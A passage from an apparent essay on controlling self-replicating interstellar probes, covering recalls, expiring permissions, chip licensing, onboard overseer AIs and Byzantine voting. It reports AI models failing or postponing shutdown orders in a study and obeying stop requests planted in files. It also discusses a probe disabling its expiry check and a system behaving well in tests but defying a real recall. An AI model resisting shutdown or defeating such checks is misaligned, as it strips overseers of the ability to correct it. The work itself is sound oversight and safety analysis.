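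Even a low limit on each probe's chance of failure may not be low enough. If each probe had a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, a population of 7,400 would probably have none. But filling the Galaxy takes about 100 billion acts of copying, by Wiley's count, which would produce about 100,000 violations at the same rate.

### Whether intelligence works against correction

MIRI's researchers doubt that any such design will survive in a very capable agent. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes corrigibility as "anti-natural". Solving hard problems means finding ways round obstacles nobody anticipated, and the same kind of thinking finds ways round a programmer's restrictions. The researchers ran workshops on the shutdown problem with mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist, and nobody found a good solution. They take this as a sign that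 real systems will be harder still.

They also argue that developers can't test an AI under the conditions that matter, because an AI too weak to overpower them is in a different position from one that could. Distance creates a similar problem for a probe. Heron's makers can cut its power while it is on the test stand but not when it is ten light-years away, and a capable planner could work out the difference.

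Several readers replied that the argument rests on a poor model of intelligence. One wrote that humans, animals and today's language models depart from strict score-maximizing all the time, partly because calculation uses energy. If so, the failure of simple mathematical agents may be weak evidence about real ones. Another compared the theory to Newton's account of gravity, which is imperfect but still useful. A third complained that MIRI's supporters count every disobedient AI as confirmation, then say the theory was only ever about superintelligence when someone finds a simpler explanation.

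Both sides could be right about different probes. Engineers might build a planner that follows habits and rules and has little tendency to maximize anything. Such behavior would be harder to guarantee in a "Philosopher" probe that can rewrite its own goals.

### Tests on current AI models

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI models in a situation a little like Heron's, where a stop order arrives mid-task and the recipient can check its signature. The team, which includes Thornley, cut off recordings of software repairs, command-line tasks and real developers' sessions at various points and inserted one of six stop requests. Over 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply 0.8% of the time in the repairs, 3.6% in the command-line tasks and 1.4% in the developers' sessions. The highest rate was 11.7%, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B on command-line tasks.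 In the developers' sessions, 61% of the failures came after the model had confirmed that the signature was valid. In separate runs without signatures, most failure rates were higher, and Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23% on the command-line tasks. The researchers also planted unauthorized stop requests in files the models read. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly obeyed 26 of 32, while Qwen obeyed none.

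These failures don't have to come from a drive to keep running. Some models called the request suspicious, some wanted to finish first, and many gave no reason. In 18.5% of the failures that the team labelled in the developers' sessions, the model accepted the request but chose the action for postponing it, possibly by mistake. Biyani and colleagues caution that the stated reasons don't establish the real ones. Thorstad notes that in an earlier test by other researchers, clearer shutdown instructions removed the resistance in three leading models. Good results are also open to doubt, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Four of the seven models showed no resistance in the developers' sessions, in 3,000 trials each. Even if those trials were independent and realistic, they would rule out only failure rates above about 0.1%, the rate that left seven probes running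 in the earlier population of 7,400.

### When copies inherit disobedience

A probe that misses an order because its receiver is off may receive the next one, but a probe that has lost its disposition to obey will ignore that one too, and may pass the fault to its copies. If the disposition survives each copying 99.9% of the time, and nothing restores it once lost, about 90% of the probes in the 100th generation will have it, and about 82% of those in the 200th.

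Heron could check each copy's control program against a version that home has signed. Comparing two files is much easier than predicting how an unfamiliar program will behave, and Nayebi proves that no general method can determine whether an arbitrarily altered agent will ever become disobedient. But the comparison works only while the program stays the same. If the probes learn from experience or redesign themselves, two uncorrupted copies may differ, and Heron would have to judge which differences matter. The check also relies on the parent, which has no reason to carry it out if it has already lost the disposition to obey.

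A recall makes the problem worse by removing the obedient probes. Suppose 1% of a population of 7,400 would ignore a recall. Afterward, 7,326 probes stop and 74 continue, with less competition for asteroids. If their number doubles every 550 years, which is how long a generation takes with hops of five light-years, the population will return to its original size in less than 4,000 years. If the fault is heritable, nearly all of the new probes will have it, and a second recall will stop almost none.

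## What a probe should do when no orders come

Even a probe that follows every order needs a plan for when none arrive. When Heron receives nothing, people at home may be content and have no orders to give, something may be blocking their signal, equipment at either end may have broken, or home may no longer exist. Heron can't tell which, so its designers have to decide before launch what it will do.

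If home transmits only when it wants a change, Heron can infer almost nothing from silence. A regular schedule makes a missed message informative. Suppose home promises to send a message every year. In any year there is a 2% chance that its transmitter goes out of service, a 0.5% chance that Heron's receiver fails for good and a 0.01% chance that a disaster destroys home. Half of all transmitter outages that prevent one message also prevent the next.

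After one missed message, a transmitter outage is the most likely cause, at 80%, and the chance that home is gone is 0.4%. After ten missed messages in a row, a broken receiver is the most likely cause, at 97%, and the chance that home is gone is still 2%. If Heron can then rule out a fault in its own receiver, the chance that home is gone rises to about 72%. The inputs behind these figures are invented, but any similar set gives a probe good reason to check its own equipment before concluding anything about home.

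### Timers on real spacecraft

Spacecraft engineers already plan for lost contact by using a command-loss timer, an on-board clock that restarts whenever a valid command arrives and triggers a stored routine if it runs out. According to Ludwig and Taylor, Voyager's controllers usually send each craft a command every week just to reset the timer. *Voyager Approach to Maintaining Science Data Acquisition*, a project document last updated in September 1997, gives the timer's length as four weeks at first, then six weeks from October 1995 on Voyager 1 and from January 1996 on Voyager 2.

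If no command arrives before a timer runs out, Voyager's computer treats the silence as a fault on board. It tries different combinations of spare receiving equipment until a command gets through. If the routine fails four times, the computer disables it and relies on a stored programme called the Backup Mission Load.

Two weeks after the timer first runs out, a Voyager craft normally cancels manoeuvres that depend on updates from Earth. About 23 weeks after the timer runs out, it switches off the heaters and the ultraviolet instrument on its camera platform. It then keeps collecting data and sending it to Earth for as long as it works. In 1997, the stored antenna directions ran until 2020 for Voyager 1 and 2017 for Voyager 2, so each craft could have kept facing Earth for two decades without another command.

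Automatic switching saved Voyager 2 in April 1978. Its fault protection had switched to the backup receiver, which had a damaged tracking circuit. Controllers switched back to the main receiver, but it soon failed completely, and they could no longer command the craft. Seven days later, the fault protection returned to the damaged backup, which Voyager 2 has used ever since. A rule that shut the craft down after a week of silence would have ended the mission before it reached Jupiter.

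Other JPL craft keep trying for longer. Morgan explains in *Fault Protection Techniques in JPL Spacecraft* that most fault responses eventually turn themselves off, but the command-loss response typically repeats until a command arrives. Possible causes of command loss include a failed ground antenna, radio interference, a craft pointing the wrong way and a mistaken command that turned off its radio. A controller who forgets to send the weekly reset can also set off the timer.

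A probe can go months without commands even when its operators are still at work, as during the Australian dish's long outage in 2025. No other dish is powerful enough to command the Voyagers, and JPL's *NASA's Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025) mentions only brief periods of operation, in August and December, between 4 May 2025 and February 2026. A timer set to expire after six weeks without a command would have run out on both craft before August, although their receivers still worked, unless controllers had lengthened it first.

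Heron would need much longer settings. If it has two receivers, two decoders and two antennas, it has eight combinations to try, which would take eight years at one message a year. A rule that stopped Heron after five years of silence could end its mission before it found the combination that worked.

### Permission that runs out

The Voyager probes were also programmed to end some operations on fixed dates. As of 1997, Voyager 1 was set to stop using its gyroscopes in 2007 and Voyager 2 in 2004, whether or not they could still receive signals from Earth. Controllers could postpone those dates if the craft had more power than expected.

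An expiring permission applies the same idea to the whole mission. The probe may operate only until a certain date, and its controllers must keep sending signed renewals to extend it. If no renewal arrives, the probe stops operating when its permission expires.

The permission must last through ordinary interruptions. Let G be the longest gap between renewals, in years, that the designers want the probe to tolerate. If home sends one renewal now and the next G years later, a stationary probe D light-years away receives them D years and D + G years from now. The permission must therefore last at least D + G years if it runs from its date of issue, or G years if it runs from receipt.

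Suppose Heron is at its target, ten light-years away, and its designers choose a gap of ten years. They can make each permission last 20 years from issue or ten years from receipt. Either way, Heron stops 20 years after home sent its last renewal, whereas a recall could have stopped it in ten. Shortening the gap reduces this delay, but not below D, because the last renewal takes D years to arrive and the probe may act until then.

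If a permission's term starts when the probe receives it, a hostile relay can store ten years' worth of renewals and release them one at a time after home has stopped sending them. Starting the term at the date of issue prevents this, but the probe then has to keep track of the date at home.

If permissions expire a fixed time after home issues them, that also limits how far the probes can spread. A permission that lasts 1,000 years expires before it can reach a probe more than 1,000 light-years away. This would enforce roughly the boundary that Benford wanted, without counting generations. Home could later move the boundary outward by issuing longer permissions.

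Renewals reach a receding probe less often than home sends them. By the probe's clock, yearly renewals arrive every √((1+β)/(1−β)) years, which is 1.1 years for Heron during its cruise, 1.7 years at 0.5c and 14 years at 0.99c. A two-year permission that runs from receipt would work for the first two probes, but the 0.99c probe would shut down 12 years before its first renewal arrived.

A permission must last even longer if its term starts when it is issued. At 0.99c, a renewal sent one year after launch reaches the probe in year 100, and one sent a year later arrives in year 200, so the first must last 199 years to remain valid until the second arrives. For a very fast probe, it may be simpler to issue a permission at launch that covers the whole flight and start requiring renewals after arrival.

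### Jamming, theft and the death of home

Jamming, or drowning a signal in noise, takes far less power near the probe than at home. At ten light-years, the one-megawatt laser in the earlier example delivers about 12,000 photons a second to each square metre of Heron's receiver. A one-watt laser with a ten-centimetre aperture would deliver about 480,000 from one astronomical unit away. The jammer would have to lie almost in line with home, or be bright enough for its light to scatter inside the telescope.

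The table compares a probe that runs until recalled with one that runs until its permission expires.

| What happens | Runs until recalled | Runs until permission expires |
|---|---|---|
| Home decides to stop it | Stops when the recall arrives, after D years | Stops D + G years after the last renewal was sent |
| Someone jams the signal | Misses the recall and keeps running | Stops, if the jamming outlasts the permission |
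| A thief has the signing key | The thief can stop it with a false recall | The thief can keep it running with false renewals |
| A disaster destroys home | Keeps running | Stops |

Jamming helps different attackers under the two rules. Rebels who want a recalled probe to continue can block the recall. A rival who wants to claim Heron's star system first would prefer the expiry rule, but would have to jam the signal for about ten years.

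Designers can combine the rules by requiring renewals and also accepting recalls. Home can then stop the probe in D years if its signal gets through, and the permission runs out if it doesn't. A recall should outrank any renewal, so that a thief's false renewals can't cancel it. Separate keys for recalls and renewals would limit what a thief could do with one stolen key. The probe should also reject any renewal longer than a fixed maximum, or a thief could extend the permission by a million years with a single message.

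Some probes will stop by mistake because renewals fail to reach them. If each yearly renewal has an independent 1% chance of being lost, a probe that stops after one missed renewal is almost certain to stop within 1,000 years. If it stops only after three misses in a row, the risk over 1,000 years falls to about 0.1%. This calculation doesn't hold for long outages, which cause many misses in a row, so designers should base how long a probe waits before stopping on the longest outage they expect.

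At that rate, a population of 7,400 probes would lose about seven in 1,000 years, and operators at home could restart them when contact returned. But in the earlier example, seven probes carried on after a recall, and any one of them could restart the expansion. Expiry is therefore attractive for self-replicating probes, because a lost message stops a probe instead of letting it continue.

Expiry also gives a score-maximizing planner a reason to keep its receiver on. Under a recall rule, Heron might gain by switching the receiver off, but under an expiry rule, that would cut off its renewals. However, expiry also gives Heron a reason to defeat the check. It can't forge home's signature, but it might set its clock back, remove the program that reads the expiry date, or build offspring without the check.

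An outside attacker could try the same thing. The Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of space cyberattacks includes tampering with a craft's system clock and with its watchdog timer, which triggers a reset or other response if software stops checking in. With expiry, a probe can stop without receiving an order, but expiry still depends on hardware that neither the probe nor its attackers can alter.

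### A probe sent as insurance

A civilization might send some probes so that something of it would survive a disaster at home. These might carry an archive, or the means to found a colony, as in Tipler's egg-cell example. An ordinary expiring permission would stop them just when they were needed.

If the probe instead keeps running until recalled, it will survive the disaster, but it will also continue if people at home are alive and can't get a recall through. Voyager's Backup Mission Load follows this rule, which is harmless there because the craft only collects data and sends it to Earth. The same rule would be much riskier for a probe with a factory.

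Under the expiry rule, home stops a probe by withholding renewals, but renewals also stop if home dies out. This creates a dilemma because the probe should respond to these cases in opposite ways, yet it receives no renewals in either.

How to respond depends on the stakes as well as the odds. Let p be the probability that home is gone. Carrying on is worth V if it is, and does harm H if home still exists and wants the probe to stop. If home would want this whenever it still exists, the probe should carry on only if

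pV > (1 − p)H

In the earlier example, p was about 2% after ten missed messages, so the probe should continue only if V is at least 50 times H. Once the probe has ruled out a receiver fault, p is 72%, and V only has to be about 0.4 times H. The result depends heavily on a probability that nobody can estimate well and on a judgement about values that the designers have to make in advance.

A designer could reverse the usual rule, so that the probe stays dormant while regular messages arrive from home and begins its work only after a long silence. This suits an archive or a seed colony that should do nothing while home survives. But anyone able to jam the messages could start the colony, and the same weakness applies to any action a probe takes in response to silence.

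An insurance probe could better tell a deliberate stop from a disaster if the people at home promised always to send a signed recall when they wanted it to stop. Silence alone would then never mean "stop". The probe could also look for artificial light or radio signals from the Solar System, although it would then be relying on its own judgement as well as a timer. A jammer could still block the recall, and a surviving civilization might be too quiet to detect from ten light-years away.

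The safest compromise is to limit what the insurance probe can do if it makes the wrong decision. It could preserve its archive indefinitely or, after a century of silence, found a single colony that could not launch more probes, so a mistake would affect only one star system. This provides less insurance than a growing population, since one accident could destroy the only copy. Sending several such probes at the start would reduce that risk without letting any of them multiply.

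### Stopping the risky work first

A probe has options between full operation and shutdown. JPL's *Fault Protection* (1995), a guide to the laboratory's engineering practice, recommends several levels of response in order of increasing severity. It also says that a false alarm shouldn't endanger the craft. If a false alarm could trigger a severe response, such as an irreversible hardware change, the craft should need two independent detections before it acts.

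Heron could suspend its activities in order of how much harm each could do. The table gives one possible schedule, assuming Heron has reached its target and home is sending yearly renewals.

| Time since last renewal arrived | What Heron suspends | What it continues |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Launching offspring | Building, surveying and maintenance, while it tests its spare receiving equipment |
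| 10 years | Mining and building copies | Surveying and maintenance |
| 100 years | Surveying | Repairs, power and listening |

Permission to launch should expire first, because launches are hard to reverse and a short delay does little harm. Heron needs a valid permission to launch only once it has finished building, so jamming renewals for five years in the middle of construction would achieve nothing. Permission for maintenance should never expire, because a probe that stops repairing its receiver can't pick up the renewal that would restart the repairs.

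Under JPL's guide, a craft should stay safe and able to receive commands for at least two weeks after a fault. *Resolving the Difficulties Encountered by JPL Interplanetary Robotic Spacecraft in Flight* (Morgan, 2011) gives the same period for Cassini, the Saturn orbiter, and Morgan expects engineers to have recovered the craft by then. At ten light-years, a fault report and its answer take 20 years to travel, so Heron's safe state would have to last for decades. To stay safe that long, the probe would need moving parts, spare components and perhaps some mining.

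Some events also shouldn't stop halfway. During a critical event, such as entering orbit, JPL puts completing the event ahead of the craft's safety. Likewise, if Heron's permission ran out while it was braking, it should finish braking and then suspend its other work. If the permission ran out during the cruise, Heron could fly past the target or stop there and wait. Stopping preserves the mission, but only a probe that reliably follows its expiry rule can be trusted to wait there.

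Under a graded response, a thief with the renewal key could still use a probe that has maintained itself for centuries. A full shutdown avoids this risk, but the risk is probably worth accepting for an expensive mission with little capacity for harm. For a self-replicating probe, designers might set a final date after which the probe permanently disables its factory but keeps its receiver and archive.

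### Chips that need a licence

The closest detailed designs for expiring permissions are proposals to control AI chips. Governments may want to disable stolen or smuggled chips, but they can't reliably send an "off" signal to hardware that someone has hidden, shielded and disconnected from the internet. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) therefore proposes a chip that stops working unless somebody keeps authorizing it.

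The chip would contain thousands of small security blocks, each controlling a simple but essential operation. A block generates a random number, called a nonce, and sends it to the authorizer. The authorizer signs a licence for that nonce, and the block checks the signature and adds to its allowance. Each operation uses some of the allowance, and the block halts its part of the chip when the allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would occupy about 0.5% of a modern AI chip.

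The nonce prevents anyone from reusing an old licence, but each renewal requires an exchange of messages, which would take 20 years for Heron. Petrie also describes a version that replaces the random number with the block's identity and a stored count of past licences. Home could predict that count and send the next licence without waiting for a request.

Measuring the allowance in work has an advantage for probes too. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), an earlier paper by Petrie, includes a sample licence for 10¹⁵ clock cycles on one chip. At 1.5 billion cycles a second, that would last almost eight days. A licence for Heron could allow it to build two offspring, however long that took. Heron couldn't extend this licence by setting back its clock, and a delayed renewal wouldn't stop its other work.

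Licences can also allow a graded response. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that either shut down when a licence expires or continue at reduced capacity. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) see licensing as a way for governments or an international body to pause chips already in service, but stress that it works only if a trusted authority controls renewal. Petrie, who proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) with three colleagues, cites that work for the idea that several parties might have to agree before a chip could run.

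Petrie acknowledges several ways the system could fail. Someone who stole the authorizer's key could issue unlimited licences, and someone who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. A break in communications would also stop the chips, so he suggests licences that last for days and a backup way to deliver them, such as a satellite link or a storage device carried by hand. An attacker could add a secret bypass during design or manufacture, and faulty blocks could stop legitimate users. He leaves open who should decide which uses to authorize.

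His remedies for key theft, such as requiring several key holders, would work for a probe as well as a chip, but his remedy for lost communications would not, because nobody can carry a licence to Heron by hand. A larger difference is that chip licensing assumes a user can't easily make an equally good chip without the security blocks. A self-replicating probe makes its own replacement parts and its offspring's computers, so it could leave the blocks out.

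## Oversight carried on board

A probe that can build its own computers needs something on board to check what it builds. It will also meet cases that no stored rule covers. Suppose Heron reaches its target in year 100 and finds microbes under the ice of a moon it had planned to mine. If it sends home for instructions, they arrive in year 120. Forethought cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with message delays of up to about three months. Heron's messages take 40 times as long each way.

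A corrigible agent accepts correction by its controller, so it is unclear what "corrigible" means when the controller is out of reach. It could mean that Heron obeys an overseer that travels with it, does what it predicts its controller would order, or accepts correction from other probes.

### Predicting what home would order

Predicting what a probe's senders would have wanted requires no extra craft and no waiting. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, studies how long institutions run by AI could keep to their founders' goals. It describes an AI that would discuss edge cases with the founders at length and store a great deal of data about them, so that it could later predict what they would have thought about a situation none of them foresaw. Writing preserves much less. The Bible, for example, doesn't record enough of its writers' views for anyone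 now to determine what they would have thought about modern technology.

The designers also have to choose whose orders Heron should predict. The people who launched it might have wanted to mine a moon that their grandchildren would want to protect. If Heron predicts what the launch generation would have ordered, it can't follow a later change of mind, and such changes are the main reason for having a recall. If it predicts what people at home would order today, it has to guess how a society has changed over a century from news at least ten years old.

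A real order may contradict the prediction. Suppose Heron puts the chance that home will ever recall it at one in 1,000, and the chance that thieves will forge a recall at 0.003%, as in the example with nine key holders. If a correctly signed recall arrives, Heron should be 97% sure that it is genuine. But if Heron trusts its predictions enough to put the chance of a real recall at one in a million, it will conclude that the order is probably forged. Designers can avoid this by making every valid order override the prediction, so that Heron relies on prediction only when it has no order from home.

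Even then, the same planner that proposes mining the moon would also predict whether the mining is allowed. A slight bias toward answers that let the mission continue could go unnoticed for centuries. A separate system whose goals don't depend on the mining would be a safer judge.

### A nightwatchman for every star

The most detailed plan for such a system grew out of a passing remark in a supplement on space governance to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, whose release in July was reported by Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China delay the creation of superintelligence until 2040. The project calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. The supplement suggests that every probe sent to colonize another star carry "a nightwatchman ASI", or artificial superintelligence, to stop the colony from launching probes to seize what belongs to others.

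Forethought developed the remark into a proposal in August. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", which enforces contracts, protects property, defends its citizens and does nothing else. Forethought argues that punishment can't keep order between galaxies, because the neighbours of a conquered galaxy might not hear of the conquest for millions of years. Something already present has to prevent the crime. The plan has five parts:

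1. Every probe that leaves the Solar System carries an overseer. Launches may have to wait until people have settled its design and rules.
2. The overseer keeps a decisive advantage over the colony that the probe founds. It monitors the growth of industry, and makes sure that any new superintelligence either shares its aims or can't interfere with it.
3. No probe leaves the colony without a copy of the overseer, and none may break the rules against wasteful races for territory.
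4. The overseer prevents a few acts, chiefly seizing other people's property, destroying the universe and causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Colonists otherwise govern themselves.
5. The overseer accepts new rules from legitimate authorities, for example after a vote or when somebody discovers a new danger.

Colonists could also ask the overseers to enforce contracts between star systems, and the overseers might collect taxes for public goods.

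The first part is stricter than necessary, as Forethought concedes in a footnote. A very slow probe, or one that can't replicate, poses no threat. But nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies, and a colony might outrun or overpower an overseer that arrived late. An overseer needs its own craft, so it must leave earlier than a recall order. At 0.2c, it would have to leave home by year 50 to reach Heron's target first, while a recall could leave as late as year 90. Home could transmit the overseer as software instead, but it would then run on computers that Heron controls.

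An overseer needs substantial resources to keep its advantage over a growing colony. Suppose it starts with as much computing power as the rest of the colony. If the rest of the colony's computing power doubles ten times and the overseer's stays the same, the overseer will have less than 0.1% of the total. It therefore needs a steady share of the factory's output, or a veto over how fast the colony grows. Each onward probe must also carry enough hardware to give its own overseer the same advantage, because even a perfect copy of the software would soon lose control if it ran on a weak computer.

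Forethought asks for 100% reliability, meaning that the expected number of failures across all civilizations and the whole future should be well below one. In a galaxy of 100 billion settled stars, keeping that number below 0.01 would require each overseer to have less than a one in ten trillion chance of ever failing. To demonstrate this by testing, engineers would need about 30 trillion independent trials without a failure. Forethought hopes for backups, error correction and formally verified software, which is mathematically proven to meet its specification, though the proof can't show that the specification forbids the right things.

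Even short prohibitions can be hard to specify. The supplement to *AI 2040* acknowledges that an advanced superintelligence might need "non-trivial reflection" to work out the exact bounds of slavery and torture. When a reader quoted this in an online discussion, one of the scenario's authors replied that AI systems might be philosophically competent enough to solve nearly all such problems, but that making them so could be very difficult. If Heron's overseer had to prevent harm to alien life, someone would have to decide whether drilling a kilometre away from the microbes counted as harm.

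### Lock-in, shared flaws and surveillance

Forethought's main worry about its own plan is lock-in, where a bad set of rules could become permanent. It argues that other plans would lock in far more of the future, such as filling the universe with a single kind of happy computation or letting a wise AI make every important decision in each star system.

However, even a short list of rules can lock in a great deal. The supplement's overseers would protect property in space, so their effect would depend on who owned it when the probes left. *AI 2040* ends with permanent property rights over cosmic resources that reflect the distribution of wealth before advanced AI. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* objects that some people could buy up others' galaxies, leaving a permanent underclass, though one that is rich by present standards. With an unbeatable overseer at every star,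 later generations could change this only through the update process.

Forethought is also concerned that every overseer could share the same flaw. Using different designs would reduce that danger but make it more likely that at least one was faulty. If each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw and all the colonies use the same one, there is a 1% chance that every overseer fails. Dividing the colonies equally among ten designs nearly eliminates that chance, but creates about a 10% chance that at least a tenth of the overseers fail. Ten designs are therefore better than one if a failure harms only its own star system, but worse if a single rogue system can destroy everything.

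Putting several designs in each probe and requiring them to agree might avoid this trade-off, since each colony would then depend on a group instead of a single design. The designs would need to be really different, though, and teams working from the same specification may misread it in the same way.

An overseer would need extensive surveillance, possibly of every large industrial site in its star system, to detect superweapons, unauthorized launches and attempts to disable it. Forethought suggests watching most closely for acts that could destroy the universe and less closely for lesser crimes such as tax evasion. Overseers could also switch themselves off once the expansion of space had carried the galaxies out of contact, because a disaster in one could then no longer reach the others. A cruel civilization could still cause suffering within its own galaxy. Forethought's support for the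 plan depends on a strong guarantee that overseers will enforce only the narrow rules.

### Keeping an overseer from drifting

An overseer that lasts for millions of years must keep the same goals for all that time. Copying errors are the easier problem. If a computer keeps three copies of each bit and each copy independently has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong about three times in a million. Adding copies reduces the error rate exponentially. But error correction can't prevent an AI's goals from shifting as it learns, because learning changes the program even when the hardware works perfectly. *AGI and Lock-in* therefore proposes several further methods for keeping the goals stable.

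One option is to store minds and consult them as judges. These could be AI systems or, if the technology existed, digital copies of human brains. When Heron finds the microbes, its overseer starts a judge from its original state and tells it only what it needs to decide the case. To reduce the effect of how the facts are presented, the overseer starts several judges, gives them the evidence in different orders and lets them discuss it. The judges can also advise on how to brief further copies.

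Systems that do routine work can return frequently to a tested state, which leaves them less time to drift. But a probe has to store some records separately from the minds it resets, so that a reset doesn't erase them. If Heron restored its command receiver to its launch state, the receiver would lose the latest sequence number and any change of key, and would again accept orders signed with a stolen key.

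Some tasks take too long to allow frequent resets. If Heron's planner studies the microbes for ten years, copies that know much less about the microbes can supervise it and approve each plan. They may not follow all its reasoning, but they can block anything catastrophic. Tools for reading the planner's internal states might let them detect a change of goals without considering the arguments that caused it. They could also test copies of the planner in simulated emergencies.

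Simulations can't cover every case. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman warn that a system could misbehave only on inputs its testers can't produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. A genuine recall is such an input, because nobody on board has home's secret key, so Heron could obey every practice recall and disobey the real one. Testers could give a copy of Heron a different public key and sign practice orders with the matching secret key, but a copy that remembered home's public key would notice the substitution.

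If the judges can't agree, a cautious institution can choose an option that is clearly not catastrophic and avoid the question in future. It could even stop all philosophical inquiry that might change its values. Stopping such inquiry would suit a probe that only guards an archive, but it would defeat the purpose of a "Philosopher" probe.

Where communication is fast enough, *AGI and Lock-in* favours a central interpreter of the goals over separate local ones. The centre can devote far more effort to a hard case. Supervisors elsewhere can then check whether a system intends to follow the centre, which is a clearer test, and a system that doesn't know what to do will ask the centre. Central rulings also prevent distant branches from developing slightly different values and fighting over them. A centre can fail, so several interpreters might settle their disagreements before publishing a ruling.

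Light delay limits this method, but part of it can still work at ten light-years. A local judge could temporarily order Heron to leave the moon alone, and the centre could confirm or reverse that ruling 20 years later. This works as long as the temporary ruling permits only reversible acts. At 1,000 light-years, a temporary ruling would last 2,000 years, so the local judge's ruling would in practice be final.

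Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for trillions of years, barring an encounter with aliens. They admit they can't identify and exclude every source of drift. They also assume that people can build AI with the intended goals and that the institution has no serious rivals. They add that repeatedly resetting and testing minds might seriously wrong those minds if they can be harmed.

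### Voting among probes

Other probes could correct Heron if enough of them agreed that it was at fault. But some of the voters may be faulty too, and a faulty probe might send opposite votes to two neighbours. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after a puzzle that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease published in 1982, in which generals must agree on a plan although some of them are traitors.

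To withstand f faulty members, a group needs at least 3f + 1. Faulty members may stay silent, so a group of n must be able to decide with n − f votes. Any two sets of n − f voters have at least n − 2f members in common. If that number is f or less, all the common members could be faulty and vote both ways, and the group could reach two opposite decisions. It must therefore be larger than f:

n − 2f > f, so n ≥ 3f + 1

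With seven probes, of which two may be faulty, a decision needs five votes. Any two groups of five share at least three probes, at least one of which is sound and won't vote for two conflicting decisions. With six probes, a decision would need four votes, and two groups of four might share only the two faulty probes.

If every message arrives within a known time, signed votes allow a group of fewer than 3f + 1 probes to tolerate f faulty ones, because two contradictory signed votes expose a faulty probe and a missing message exposes a silent one. Between stars, a missing message may only mean that a receiver was off, so designers should plan for 3f + 1 probes.

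The bound doesn't give the probability that more than f probes will be faulty. The table is based on the assumption that each probe has an independent 1% chance of being faulty. The last column adds a 0.1% chance that all the probes have the same flaw.

| Probes voting | Faulty probes withstood | Chance of too many faults, if independent | Chance with a possible shared flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | 1.1% |
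| 4 | 1 | 0.06% | 0.16% |
| 7 | 2 | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 3 | 0.0002% | 0.1% |

If faults are independent, increasing the number of probes from four to ten makes failure about 300 times less likely. If the probes may share a flaw, the risk never falls below 0.1%, however many vote. Heron's descendants all run copies of one program, so an argument or a faulty sensor reading that misleads one will probably mislead the rest. *AGI and Lock-in* recommends majority votes among systems with slightly different backgrounds to guard against random drift. Such votes offer little protection against a mistake that every copy makes.

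A contributor to *Probability of s-risk*, an online discussion, sees identical copies as a strength. In this view, governing systems with exactly the same values would act alone at each star and coordinate loosely, like ants in a colony, and could still organize a galaxy-wide response to an invasion of self-replicating probes. Identical values would make agreement easy, but that agreement would be no evidence that the decision was right.

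Self-replicating probes can also add voters by copying themselves. A group of 100 can withstand 33 faulty members. If one faulty probe doubles its numbers six times while the other 99 build nothing, the group grows to 163 members, 64 of them faulty, but can withstand only 54. Giving each star system one vote would slow this down, although a lineage that settled more systems would still gain more votes. A voter list fixed by home would prevent it, but it would also exclude most later generations.

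Voting is also slow. To guarantee agreement despite three faulty members, ten probes may need four rounds of messages, even when every message arrives on schedule. If the probes are up to ten light-years apart, that could take 40 years, twice as long as Heron would wait for an answer from home. After the vote, the losing probe still has to accept the result, unless an overseer on board can enforce it.

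### Whether oversight must come before expansion

In *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, published in June 2025, Jordan Stone argues that government should come before expansion because some disasters might spread through a whole galaxy. These include self-replicating weapons and vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a more stable state that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. Stone gives a 50% chance that vacuum decay is possible. Damon Binder, whom Forethought cites, gives about a 25% chance that an advanced civilization could deliberately trigger it.

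Since one of many independent star systems would eventually cause such a disaster, Stone wants the governing system to travel with the settlers or ahead of them. It must also be impossible to overthrow or evade, know every route to disaster, observe all relevant activity and have the power to stop it. It must bring any emerging alien civilizations into the arrangement too. Stone says some of these conditions basically describe God, and concludes that people may need to create a superintelligence before they leave.

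By the same reasoning, even excellent overseers would only postpone the disaster. In the earlier example, 7,400 systems, each with a one in 10,000 chance of disaster per millennium, had a 52% chance of at least one disaster in that time. Overseers that cut the risk a millionfold would reduce this to less than one in a million, but over a billion years the chance would reach 52% again. Lasting safety requires the risk to keep falling, so either the overseers must keep improving or fewer and fewer people must be able to cause such a disaster.

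One reader replied that humanity will almost certainly create a superintelligence long before it has an interstellar civilization, and that this superintelligence will solve the problem by governing whatever people settle. Stone answered that the decisive moment comes earlier, with the first interstellar mission, which rapid progress in AI could make possible before anyone has built a superintelligence able to govern it.

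Stone also accepts that an early launch might not be fatal. The first missions would probably be slow, and faster craft could overtake them with an offer to join the governing system, but the settlers might refuse and could be well placed to defend themselves. Stone has since suggested sending similar AI systems to every star and updating them from a central place that acts as a cultural anchor. The updates would cover newly discovered dangers and advances in moral theory. Stone acknowledges that this centre would be a single point of failure, and that the danger would be much smaller if advanced civilizations tended to reach the same moral conclusions anyway.

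Stone's argument is strongest against a launch that allows further launches without permission. It is weak against a single probe that can't replicate, or against Heron if a reliable limit prevents its offspring from leaving. Forethought exempts slow or non-replicating craft for the same reason.

### Who corrects the overseer

One objection to an onboard overseer is that designers who can't trust Heron's planner to accept correction need some reason to trust an overseer of similar ability. Adding a second overseer to watch the first would raise the same doubt.

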